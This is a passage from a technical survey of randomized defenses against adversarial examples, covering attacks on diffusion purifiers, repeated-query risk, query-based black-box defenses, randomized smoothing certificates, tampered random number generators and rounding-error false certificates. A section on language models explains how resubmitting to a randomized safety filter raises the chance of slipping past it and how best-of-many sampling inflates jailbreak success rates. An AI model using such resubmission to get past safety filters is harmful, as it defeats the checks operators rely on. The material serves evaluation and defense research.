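| Li and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps × 20 draws | exact | 45.83% |

In every row, the attacker knew the networks and the noise distribution but not the particular noise drawn. The figures below 50% come from three teams with different code and somewhat different classifiers, and they agree to within about three points. Li and colleagues also ran the convergence check that DRIFT's evaluation failed. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both within the variation between runs.

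### Attacks that know the draws

The 16.8% figure that sometimes appears next in this series was measured on a different purifier. Liu and colleagues built a DDPM version of DiffPure with a smaller denoising network and varied what the attacker knew about the noise. Accuracy was 47.27% when the attacker knew none of the noise, 45.41% when the attacker knew the initial noise ε, and 35.25% when the attacker knew the noise z_t added during denoising. It fell to 16.80% only when the attacker knew both. The DDIM version lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew ε, because ε is its only source of randomness.

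Liu and Wei independently ran a similar experiment. They computed each random seed from a base seed, the image's position in the test set and the denoising step number, so the purifier applied the same noise to a given image on every pass, both during the attack and in the final test. They attacked the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD, using exact gradients.

With fresh draws, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with one draw per step and 59.3% under EOT with 15 draws per step. When the attack and the test shared the draw, accuracy was 23.7% and varied little across three base seeds. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 86% either way. On ImageNet at 4/255, where exact gradients were too computationally demanding, sharing the draw reduced accuracy under a substitute-gradient attack from 63.7% to 29.5%.

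Compression explains the 23.7% accuracy. For a fixed draw, purification shrinks a small random change to about 23% of its size, so a perturbation of 8/255 is closer to 2/255 when it reaches the classifier. Liu and Wei measured how small a perturbation has to be before the classifier alone resists it, combined this with the compression rate, and predicted an accuracy of 26.0%. With 10 noising steps instead of 100, purification shrank changes only to 55% of their size, and accuracy with a shared draw was 0.1%.

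They also found that the direction of the attack depends heavily on the random draw. The perturbations that PGD found for the same image under two different fixed draws had an average correlation of 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean unrelated directions. Perturbations from EOT had an average correlation of 0.17 with those for a fixed draw. Liu and Wei conclude that EOT is a transfer attack, because it optimizes the image against an average over many purifiers and the test then uses one purifier that the attack never saw. In support, they crafted images for one fixed draw and tested them on another. Accuracy was 77.4%, similar to ordinary PGD with fresh draws.

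### The dispute over the fixed-draw figure

Liu and Wei divide measured robust accuracy into "bona fide robustness", which is the accuracy with a shared draw, and a "randomness residual", which they attribute to gradient masking. By their account, 23.7 points of the 59.3% are real robustness, and the other 35.6 exist only because randomness made the attack less effective.

This is hard to accept under the usual threat model, in which the attacker must attack one set of draws and is then evaluated on another. The fixed-draw figure reflects the known-draw error, and the fresh-draw figure reflects the hidden-draw error, which can actually be lower.

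The low correlations don't show that EOT failed either. Suppose the best attack directions for different draws have an average correlation of c. Then no single direction can have an average correlation above √c with them, and their mean direction reaches this limit. For c = 0.08, the limit is about 0.29, and an average of only 15 directions should reach about 0.22. The measured 0.17 is a little below that, though the comparison is rough because EOT averages gradients at each step, not finished perturbations. Most of the mismatch that Liu and Wei observed would remain for any attacker who can't see the draw.

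They were still right to suspect the higher figure, but for another reason. The two teams tested almost the same defense, with the same published diffusion model, the same type of classifier and nearly the same test images.

| Attacker's knowledge and method | Liu and Wei | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Draw hidden, one sampled draw per step | 71.9% | 60.25% |
| Draw hidden, EOT | 59.3% (40 steps × 15 draws) | 47.27% (20 × 10), 41.02% (200 × 20) |
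| Draw known | 23.7% | 16.80% |

Judging by the 41.02%, Liu and Wei's 59.3% overestimated hidden-draw accuracy by about 18 points, so roughly half of their 35.6-point residual came from a weakness of the attack. The lowest figures in the table for hidden and known draws still differ by 24 points, and a stronger attack could lower either one.

Liu and colleagues interpret the gap differently. They agree that the purifier is poor at removing adversarial perturbations, but they treat randomness as a separate source of robustness. To check this, they fixed 128 sets of noise, gave the attacker all of them, and had the attacker take a single step along the exact average gradient. The loss rose much less than when the attacker targeted one known set. Sampling error can't explain this, because the attacker averaged over every possible draw. The evidence is limited because one gradient step is a weak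 attack, and an attack on the average loss can miss images that fool the classifier on many of the draws.

A claim about a system with fresh, secret draws should use the hidden-draw figure, provided the attack was strong enough. The fixed-draw result still helps the defender estimate how much robust accuracy would remain if the random numbers leaked.

In 2023, Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of fixing the seed and found much higher accuracies for DiffPure, 67% with one fixed seed and 88% with fresh draws. The 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images, so their attack had almost no effect when the draw varied. Under the threat model of the later tests, the 67% must also be well above the true value, because attackers who don't know the draw have since reduced accuracy to about 46%, and knowing it can't hurt an attacker.

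Gradient quality is the most plausible reason for the difference between 67% and 23.7%, since Lee and Kim changed the result by 28 points by replacing only the gradient. The diffusion models may also contribute. Liu and Wei chose one that works in discrete steps because the numerical solvers used by continuous-time models, such as the one in the original DiffPure, can mask gradients. Lucas and colleagues' comparison still shows that fresh draws made their attack less effective, but its 21-point gap doesn't measure how much less effective a strong attack becomes when the attacker doesn't know the draw.

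### DiffHammer and gradients that cancel

The agreement around 46% means that PGD with EOT has probably converged, but it may have converged on the wrong target, as averaged PGD did against random ensembles. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this also happens with purification.

Suppose that, for 40% of draws, moving the image in a certain direction makes the classifier fail. For the other 60%, the gradient is equally large but points the opposite way, and no permitted perturbation fools the classifier. Along the first direction, the gradient averages to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so EOT moves the image the opposite way. This raises the loss on draws where the attack can't succeed, while lowering it on the 40% where it could. An attacker who ignored the resistant draws would reach an error probability of 40%.

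DiffHammer is designed to find and attack the vulnerable draws. Like the statistical method expectation-maximization, it alternates between two steps, estimating which sampled purifications share a weakness and updating the image using mainly the gradients from those purifications. Wang and colleagues also changed the score. At each step of the attack, they purify the current image ten times and count a success if any label is wrong. They chose this rule to represent an attacker who can resubmit an image about ten times before the system blocks further attempts.

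Under this rule, their implementation reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22.66%, compared with 36.91% for PGD with ordinary averaging. These figures are not comparable with the 46% above because that figure counts one label per attacked image.

### DiffBreak: corrected gradients and two scoring rules

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, inspected the code behind earlier attacks and found that even checkpointing often gave the wrong gradient. In some implementations, rounding made the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. DiffHammer's code ran the purifier in small steps but computed the gradient as if the steps had been large. Attack libraries also purified samples one at a time, which was so slow that researchers used few draws and got noisy averages. *DiffBreak* processes the draws in parallel, up to 128 at once on CIFAR-10,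 and saves all the random numbers so that the backward pass can reuse them.

Another error affects guided purifiers, which steer the denoising toward the incoming image. The attacker's changes affect the output through both the noisy starting image and the guidance, but earlier code ignored the guidance when computing gradients. The purifier MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so attacks on it had no meaningful gradient. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing gradient restored, a majority vote over 128 purifications was right on 25.78% of images, and all 128 labels were right on 2.73%.

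For DiffPure with one purification per image, Kassis and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 48.05%. They present this as a drop from the 62.11% in Liu and colleagues, which overstates the gain from their new gradients. The 62.11% is DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack before the scoring fix, and PGD had already lowered it to 48.93% in that earlier paper. The new attack did, however, reach its result in only ten steps. With 256 test images, the sampling error is about three points, so the result agrees with the other estimates between 46% and 49%.

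The corrections have a larger effect under DiffHammer's rule. When Kassis and colleagues reran the DiffHammer attack with their own gradients, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 22.66% to 10.16%. They also scored a majority vote over ten purifications. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure and GDMP, an early guided purifier.

| Purifier and attack | All ten labels right | Majority right |
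|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, no attack | 89.06% | 91.02% |
| DiffPure, ordinary averaging | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure, DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP, no attack | 91.80% | 92.19% |
| GDMP, ordinary averaging | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| GDMP, DiffHammer | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that selecting vulnerable draws is unnecessary once the gradients are correct, and sometimes harmful. The GDMP results under the majority vote support this conclusion. They attribute the small differences in the middle column to chance, but the difference for DiffPure is 7 points, or 18 of 256 images, which is more than chance would usually produce. Selection seems to have helped there, under the rule DiffHammer was designed for, so an evaluator should run both attacks.

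They also state a theorem that an adaptive attack modifies the parameters of the diffusion model, but the network's weights don't change during an attack. The proof shows that the averaged gradient points toward inputs whose purified versions the classifier gets wrong more often. This undermines the idea that a purifier always returns a safe, natural image, but it doesn't show how often an attack will succeed.

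The 17.19% is easy to confuse with the 16.80% that Liu and colleagues measured when the attacker knew the draw and the system labeled the image once. In the 17.19% experiment, the attacker didn't know the draw but needed only one wrong label out of ten to succeed.

Kassis and colleagues also counted a single misclassified draw at any step of the attack as a success. They ran up to 100 steps, tested ten draws at each, and stopped at the first success, so an image could face up to 1,000 draws. Even if each version of the image were misclassified on only one draw in 200, the attack would almost certainly record a success. The 17.19% accuracy therefore applies to an attacker who submits every intermediate version. Accuracy is probably higher against an attacker who submits only the finished image, ten times, and testing the saved images on fresh draws would show by how much.

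Kassis and colleagues recommend the majority vote as a more robust way to deploy purification, citing the rise from 17.19% when all ten labels must be right to 39.45% under the vote. But any image with ten right labels also has a majority of right labels, so the vote can't score lower on the same labels. The vote should instead be compared with a single purification, for which they report 48.05%. That figure comes from a shorter attack, so it doesn't show that voting hurts, but these results give no evidence that voting helps under attack.

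The vote also failed against a different kind of perturbation. Kassis and colleagues adapted a method for removing image watermarks. It makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of a maximum change per color value. Noise hides such changes less well than it hides pixel-level ones. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. These images can lie outside the 8/255 perturbation set, so they don't refute a claim limited to that set. But an operator whose attackers face no such limit can't rely on any of the accuracies above.

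## Repeated attempts, fresh draws and fixed draws

Kassis and colleagues tested diffusion purification with up to 1,000 draws per image and counted a single wrong label as a successful attack. Real attackers may also have many chances, as when a malware author resends a file that the filter caught.

### At least one success in k attempts

Suppose an altered image x' has error probability p, and the system makes a fresh, independent draw for every query. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

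1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 1%, the attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success. The formula's value never exceeds kp and is close to it when kp is small. A defender who wants to keep the risk below 1% over 100 attempts therefore needs p to be about 0.01%.

Each attempt uses a new draw, so it succeeds with probability at most H, the hidden-draw error, regardless of what happened before. The highest success probability over k attempts is therefore 1 − (1 − H)ᵏ. An attacker who already has the worst x' reaches it by resubmitting that image, so switching between images doesn't help.

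An average of H over the inputs isn't enough to calculate this risk. The three systems below all have an average hidden-draw error of 5%.

| Hidden-draw error of the inputs | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every input | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 50% on a tenth of inputs, 0% on the rest | 5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100% on a twentieth of inputs, 0% on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

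The first and last rows are the extremes. For a given average, the success rate over k attempts is highest when all inputs have the same error probability and lowest when each input either always fails or never fails. So if the average is 5%, 100 attempts could succeed on anywhere between 5% and 99.4% of inputs. A threshold claim is much more useful here. If at least 95% of inputs have a hidden-draw error of at most 0.01%, 100 attempts per input succeed on at most about 6% of inputs.

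### Resubmitting ordinary images

Lucas and colleagues studied an attacker who repeatedly sends the same input. They call the effect of this repetition the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something. It matters most when the attacker can query easily and without risk, and when a single success is valuable.

They tested randomized smoothing by running the underlying network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They split the resulting labels into groups of n and treated the most common label in each group as one prediction. This gave them an error probability for each image, which they used to calculate the chance that N predictions in a row are all correct. For comparison, they built a version with a fixed draw.

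As the number of attempts grew, the accuracy of the random version fell below that of the fixed version for every number of copies n tested, including the 100 used in the original work on smoothing. The attacker submitted ordinary test images without optimizing them, so the experiment measures how often ordinary mistakes turn up at least once. Resubmission would probably do more damage with altered images, because an attacker can choose ones on which the vote is close.

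If the random version labels an image correctly with probability c, it does so N times in a row with probability cᴺ, which is at most c. The fixed version gives the same answer every time, so repetition doesn't change its accuracy. Lucas and colleagues write this as a guarantee, but it holds only on average over the choice of the fixed draw. A fixed draw that mislabels an image does so every time, while the random version still has some chance of getting it right.

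They conclude that defenses should "eschew randomness whenever possible, both in deployment and in evaluation". But their comparison favors the fixed version, because repeating the same input is the only strategy that can't work against a fixed draw.

### What an attacker can learn from a fixed draw

In the earlier example with three classifiers, each of three images fools a different one. Suppose the defender picks a classifier at the start of a session and keeps it. If the attacker submits x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn, one of them must succeed. If the defender instead draws a new classifier for each query, the probability that at least one of the three attempts succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27.

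| Attempts | Fresh draws | Fixed draw, same image | Fixed draw, different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| 10 | 98% | 33% | 100% |

An attacker can retry against fresh draws and can learn a fixed draw. Which is worse depends on the known-draw error, K. Against a fixed draw, the success probability cannot exceed K however many attempts are made, because K already counts every draw for which some x' works. Against fresh draws, the success probability approaches 1 as attempts increase, on every input where H is above zero. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ all fooled only the first classifier, K would be 1/3. The attacker's success probability against a fixed draw would then stay at 33%, while the probability that at least one of ten attempts against fresh draws succeeds would be 98%.

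So the advice to avoid randomness is sound when K is low and the attacker has many attempts, but much weaker when K is close to 1. Attackers who knew the draw reduced the accuracy of diffusion purifiers to between 17% and 24%, so fixing a purifier's noise would protect few images against an attacker who can work out what the noise is.

How fast an attacker learns the draw depends on what the system returns. If it returns only labels, each failed attempt reveals only that the x' just tried doesn't work. Confidence scores reveal more. If the three classifiers give the original photograph different scores, one harmless query identifies the classifier in use, and the next query succeeds.

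Voting reduces the difference between fixed and fresh draws. Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against both versions of smoothing and found about the same robust accuracy once each prediction used five or more noisy copies. A vote over many copies depends little on which copies the system uses, so knowing them helps the attacker less.

A defender can also tie the draw to the input. *ADS-C* (2026), a defense against people who copy a classifier by collecting its answers, does this in part of its method. The paper warns that fresh randomness is "invertible by repetition", since averaging many answers to the same query recovers the original signal. When the draw is tied to the input, repeating a query gives the attacker no new information, but the classifier also repeats any mistake it makes on that input.

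This protection is incomplete against adversarial examples because an attacker can change one color value by one level, which hardly alters the image but may produce a new draw. Submitting many near-identical images then works like resubmitting one image with fresh draws. The rule that turns images into draws must also stay secret, or an attacker could test near copies offline and submit only one with a favorable draw.

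### How noise slows an attacker who relies on queries

So far we have assumed the attacker has a good x'. A black-box attacker has to find one by submitting images and reading the scores, and randomness can make this search much slower.

Without access to the network, the attacker can estimate a gradient by comparing two queries. They submit x' and a copy changed by a small step of size μ in a random direction u, then calculate

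[score(x' + μu) − score(x')] / μ.

If the result is negative, moving along u lowers the score of the correct label. Other attacks skip the gradient and keep any random change that lowers this score.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add Gaussian noise of size ν to the image at every query. When an attacker compares the scores from two queries, they differ partly because of the attacker's step, of size μ, and partly because of the noise. A smaller step reduces the true difference but not the noise, so the ratio ν/μ largely determines how misleading the comparison is.

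Suppose a step lowers the true score by 0.001, and the noise shifts each returned score by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01. A single comparison of the scores before and after the step correctly shows a decrease 53% of the time. The average of 100 comparisons is right 76% of the time, and the average of 1,000 is right 99% of the time. The attacker can therefore recover the signal, but needs 2,000 queries to do so for one direction.

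A larger step often requires fewer queries. If it lowers the score by 0.01, one comparison is right 76% of the time. When Qin and colleagues set the noise and the step to the same size on CIFAR-10, NES, a standard gradient-estimating attack, almost never failed. But the gradient estimate becomes inaccurate when the step is too large. On ImageNet, raising the step size μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

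Qin and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of queries, which grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². At ν/μ = 20, it is about 860 times the bound without noise. However, this is an upper bound on the queries an attacker needs, and a defender needs a lower bound. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make this objection in *Dashed Line Defense*. The theorem that Qin and colleagues use to argue that averaging has limited value has the same problem. Its bound stays high even with infinitely many repeats, although the attacker would then see the exact average score without noise.

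Their experiments show the effect of averaging more clearly. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet with ν = 0.02. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes.

| Attack and query budget | No averaging | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 10,000 queries | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| NES, 10,000 queries × number of repeats | 23.8% | 29.5% | 30.9% |
| Square Attack, 10,000 queries | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |

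With a fixed query budget, averaging over ten repeats leaves NES a tenth as many steps, and the attack does slightly worse. Averaging helps NES when the budget is larger, and it helps Square Attack even when the budget stays the same. An evaluator who tested only NES with 10,000 queries would conclude that averaging doesn't work against this defense.

### Defenses from 2026 and their query budgets

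*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the class scores by one random number, for instance between 0.5 and 10. This never changes which class has the highest score, so the label isn't random. Any image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one every time. In a CIFAR-10 test of an undefended network, Square Attack found such an image for every photograph, after 115 queries on average. The defense only makes these images harder to find.

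Averaging over repeated queries counteracts the randomness and makes adversarial examples easier to find. In the paper's tests, Square Attack succeeded on 40% of images without averaging, 50% with five repeats and 55% with ten. On a separate sample of images, it succeeded on 74% with 100 repeats. The paper acknowledges that enough repeats could remove the randomness.

It also reports that the attack's success rate rose only from 51% to 56% when the query budget grew from 1,000 to 10,000, and interprets this as a sign of "genuine robustness". More likely, the attack got stuck, since the adversarial images still exist and heavier averaging found more of them. An attacker who sees all the class probabilities may not need to repeat queries. For every pair of classes, the defense multiplies the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities by the same random number. Dividing one of these logarithms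 by another cancels that number, unless rounding has erased the smaller probabilities. The paper's adaptive attack on its own defense uses only averaging.

The Dashed Line Defense of Fu and colleagues also keeps the label and distorts the scores. It divides the range of the margin (the gap between the top two scores) into intervals. Within each interval, some true margins map to an upper branch, where the reported margin rises as the true one rises, and others map to a lower branch, where the reported margin falls as the true one rises. An attacker who sees a lower reported margin therefore can't tell whether the true margin fell or rose.

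Fu and colleagues considered choosing the branch at random but made their default version deterministic, because an attacker could repeat a query until two different answers appear. The larger answer must come from the upper branch, which is a reliable guide for the attacker. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when both branches are equally likely. The correct figure is three, because each query after the first has a 50% chance of giving the other answer.

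Their experiments would not have revealed this weakness, because none of the four attack tactics they tested repeats a query to expose both branches. On one network, under the strongest tactic, the random version kept 61.3% accuracy and the deterministic one 60.9%. Their main theorem has the same gap. It shows that a standard attack with infinitely many queries almost never beats the random version, but it covers only an attack that compares each new image with the best one so far and never repeats a query.

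The 60.9% may also overstate the defense's robustness, because a better adaptive attack could lower it a lot. The tactic that produced it was the most damaging one against the defense, but it is a weak attack in general. It left the same network at 58.1% with no defense, while the standard attack reduced the undefended network to 1.6%.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) likewise chose a deterministic defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, because attackers can average random noise away. Their defense alters the scores so that the gradient an attacker estimates points in a misleading direction. Averaging ten identical answers wastes queries, and it lowered Square Attack's success rate on one ImageNet network from 33.8% to 24.0%. The defense's worst case is at least 33.8%, the plain attack's success rate, although the paper gives it as 30.1%,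 the higher of two adaptive results.

All of these defenses keep all or nearly all of the original network's labels, so their robustness claims are about how much searching an attacker must do to find an image that works. Such a claim means little without a query budget. Javeri and colleagues allow 1,000 queries per image, Fu and colleagues allow 2,500 in their main tests, and *Random Logit Scaling* allows 10,000, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Setting a budget also means assuming that the operator can limit an attacker's total queries. A limit of 1,000 queries per account doesn't stop someone with 50 accounts. An attacker who finds a working image on another network may need only one query.

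### Language models that can change their answer

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, usually picking each at random from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely option. A model used at a higher temperature to flag harmful messages, or to judge which of two answers is better, is a randomized classifier with a fresh draw for every call. A filter that misses a particular message 2% of the time has a 64% chance of missing it at least once in 50 submissions.

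*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers report the rate at which models comply with requests they should refuse. One published comparison made a method with an 89% success rate look far stronger than one with 31%, although the first figure counted the best of 392 responses to each request and the second used a single response. If each response has only a 1% chance of success, 392 responses will include at least one success 98% of the time.

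They also found a real case where the average success probability isn't enough to describe vulnerability to repeated attempts. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests at various settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

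The success rate over k responses also doesn't determine the rate for a single response. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that about 42% of 50 unmodified requests succeeded at least once in 100 responses, and notes that this doesn't estimate the single-response probability. By the formula above, a rate of 42% is compatible with an average single-response probability anywhere from 0.5% to 42%. Scoring errors also accumulate over repeated responses. A scorer that mislabels 1% of harmless responses as successes would report at least one false success in 63% of sets of 100 harmless responses. The 42% comes from manual inspection, while three automatic scoring procedures gave 50%, 80% and 100% for the same experiment.

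Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but may not remove it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which model judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In a small test reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge at temperature 0 compared each of 50 pairs of answers ten times, and its verdict varied on ten of the pairs. An operator who wants to treat such a system as deterministic should first check it with repeated calls.

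## Voting over many draws: smoothing certificates and derandomization

A majority vote over many draws can ensure that the answer to a given input almost never changes, so an attacker gains little by resubmitting it. When the draws are Gaussian noise, it is also possible to prove that no small alteration to the input changes the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the tightest possible version of this proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The proof applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, but a deployed system counts finitely many, and claims about smoothing often fail to distinguish the two.

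### The ideal vote and its radius

Take any classifier f, called the base classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every color value of an image x. The vote classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy image. Suppose the top label has probability at least p, with p above 1/2. Then g returns the same label for every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

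R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, so a top label with probability 97.7% gives a radius of 2σ.

The proof asks how much probability the top label can lose when the attacker moves the image by a distance d. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The loss is greatest if f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement, because the cloud then heads straight for it. In that worst case the top label's probability falls from p to

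Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than R. The argument assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks of any size.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't justify a larger radius, though a particular network may still be more robust than its certificate guarantees. When they attacked certified ImageNet photographs, they found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of them and within 2R for 53%.

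### CERTIFY and PREDICT

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their CERTIFY procedure has four steps:

1. Label 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Label 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on the label's probability. The bound may be too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
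4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius R calculated from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because the first hundred are biased toward whichever label they selected.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 copies agree. If the label's true probability were q, this would happen with probability q¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 0.001 for every q below about 0.99993. The lower bound on q is therefore 0.99993, Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81, and the radius is about 1.9. No image can get a larger radius with these settings, and using a million copies would raise the maximum only to 2.2. Disagreement among the copies affects the radius much more. If 1,000 of the 100,000 copies get a different label, the radius drops to about 1.15.

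An ℓ2 radius of 1.9 covers the usual ℓ∞ perturbation set on CIFAR-10, because changing all 3,072 color values by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. On a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph, changing every color value by the same amount moves the image a distance of about 12, far outside the certified radius.

PREDICT answers live queries and uses fewer copies, such as 100. It compares the counts of the two most common labels and abstains if the split could plausibly come from tossing a fair coin. With α = 0.001 and all 100 votes going to two labels, PREDICT returns the top label only if it gets at least 67 votes.

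### From three guarantees to one claim

"The vote classifier returns the same label everywhere within R of x" is a statement about g that is either true or false for a given x and R, with no probability of failure. If it is true, no search inside the ball will find a point that g labels differently.

A certificate's 99.9% confidence refers to the random sampling in CERTIFY. With α = 0.001, a run on x returns a false certificate with probability at most 0.1%. This doesn't mean that 0.1% of the ball is unsafe or that one attack in a thousand works.

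PREDICT draws new noise on every call, so each call has a separate chance of error. On any input, the probability over that noise that it returns a label other than g's is at most α. Otherwise, it returns g's label or abstains.

For a photograph x with correct label c, on which CERTIFY returned c and a radius of 1.9, these guarantees combine into one valid claim:

With at least 99.9% confidence over the certification noise, for every x' within 1.9 of x, each call to PREDICT on x' returns c or abstains with probability at least 99.9%. This assumes the attacker fixes x' before PREDICT draws its noise.

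If only wrong labels count as errors, the hidden-draw error on this photograph is therefore at most 0.1%. The claim gives no such bound on the known-draw error, because an attacker who knew PREDICT's 100 noise patterns could look for an x' on which those particular copies produce a wrong majority.

### What abstention costs

The claim would hold even if PREDICT always abstained. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force frequent abstentions by moving the image almost to the edge of the ball, where the vote is nearly tied. The table applies the worst-case formula to the example above, with 100 copies per prediction.

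| Distance of x' from x | Lowest possible probability of the top label | Chance that PREDICT abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.5% | practically 0 |
| 1.5 | 79% | 0.2% |
| 1.75 | 62% | 81% |
| 1.9 | 50.5% | 99.9% |

An operator who can't tolerate abstentions should claim a radius of 1.5 here instead of 1.9. How much an abstention matters depends on how the system handles the undecided input. If a malware filter lets undecided files through, an attacker only needs to cause an abstention. If it sends them to an analyst, the attacker can overload the analyst.

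The middle column is also useful for a system that skips the vote and labels a single noisy copy. That system's hidden-draw error is at most 3.5% at a distance of 1.0 and at most 21% at 1.5.

Without an attack, abstentions are less common. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, PREDICT abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The extra copies raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 69%, but they also raised the share of wrong answers from 23% to 30%, because most of the abstentions had been on photographs that g gets wrong. They also increased the time per prediction from 0.15 seconds to 15 seconds.

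### Many calls and many certificates

If each call has up to a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong label in 1,000 calls can be as high as 63%. Most altered images carry much less risk. At a distance of 1.5, the runner-up has at most a 21% chance of winning each vote and would need 67 votes out of 100 to be returned, which practically never happens. Near the edge of the ball, the chance of a wrong label is about 0.04% per call, or roughly one in three over 1,000 calls. Lowering α to one in a million limits the risk to 0.1% over 1,000 calls, but the winner then needs 75 votes out of 100, so PREDICT abstains more often.

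False certificates accumulate in a similar way. Among 500 certified images, the chance that at least one certificate is false can be as high as 39%. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, and the correction they derive for false certificates lowers this to 48% with 99.9% confidence. The correction covers only those 500 photographs. Generalizing to others adds a sampling error of about four percentage points either way.

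### The ball around the received input

In a benchmark, x is an unaltered image with a known label. A live system receives x', which someone may already have altered, so running CERTIFY on it gives a ball around x', not around the original image.

That ball can still show that an attack did not change the label. If its radius is 1.9 and the attacker moved the original image by less than 1.9, the original lies inside the ball, so g gives both images the same label. But g may have been wrong about the original. An attacker who moves the image further than the original's certified radius may also reach an x' with a wrong label and a large certified radius. A large radius at run time is therefore no evidence that the label is correct.

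### Noise from a tampered generator

The theorem requires Gaussian noise, and someone else may control the software that generates it. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson modified PCG64, the default random number generator in the Python library NumPy. For each noise value, NumPy takes 64 random bits. Eight select a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 determine the position within the slice. One of their attacks changes only the sign bit, turning some or all of the negative values positive.

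They ran CERTIFY on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies per image. The strongest version of the attack, which makes all the noise positive, inflated the certified radius to more than 1.5 times the genuine one for 28% of the images whose label stayed the same. The largest increase was 81-fold, probably on an image with a genuine radius close to zero. A milder version, which flips only some of the signs, inflated 9% of the radii to more than 1.5 times their genuine values.

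NIST's randomness tests, run with default settings, did not detect the tampering. The tests are applied to the raw bits, where a change to one bit in 64 is easy to miss. Dahiya and colleagues also say that an operator who only watches accuracy wouldn't notice the attack. That is doubtful for the strongest version, which produces the same all-positive noise as a cruder attack they tried that cut accuracy from 75% to 63%. Counting the negative noise values would also expose it. An evaluator should test the noise after its conversion to a Gaussian as well as the raw bits.

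### Rounding errors that invalidate the proof

Even a random number generator that no one has tampered with can't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) used this to produce a false certificate with one line of code. Their base classifier takes a single number and returns 1 if subtracting 210/255 and adding it back gives exactly the same number, and 0 otherwise.

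With exact arithmetic, the answer would always be 1. On a computer, the subtraction can lose the last few digits. Adding 210/255 back restores the input almost every time if the input is already a rounded sum of 210/255 and some noise, but only 46% of the time if it is 0 plus noise.

With σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 get the label 1, so CERTIFY returns a radius of 1.9, as in the example above. But the majority label is 0 at the input 0, which is only 0.82 away.

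The proof relies on overlap between the noisy copies of nearby images. In exact arithmetic, a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other, so the votes at the first image carry information about the votes at the second. Rounding destroys much of this overlap. Voráček and Hein estimate that for two CIFAR-10 images differing by at most two levels per color value, the chance that a noisy copy of one could also have come from the other can be as low as 2 in 10 million. A base classifier can therefore treat the two images' noisy copies differently.

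They also constructed an image classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images grouped into two classes. Each of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest vendor could build this behavior into a normal network to pass an inspection on a known test set. There is no sign that ordinary networks behave this way by accident.

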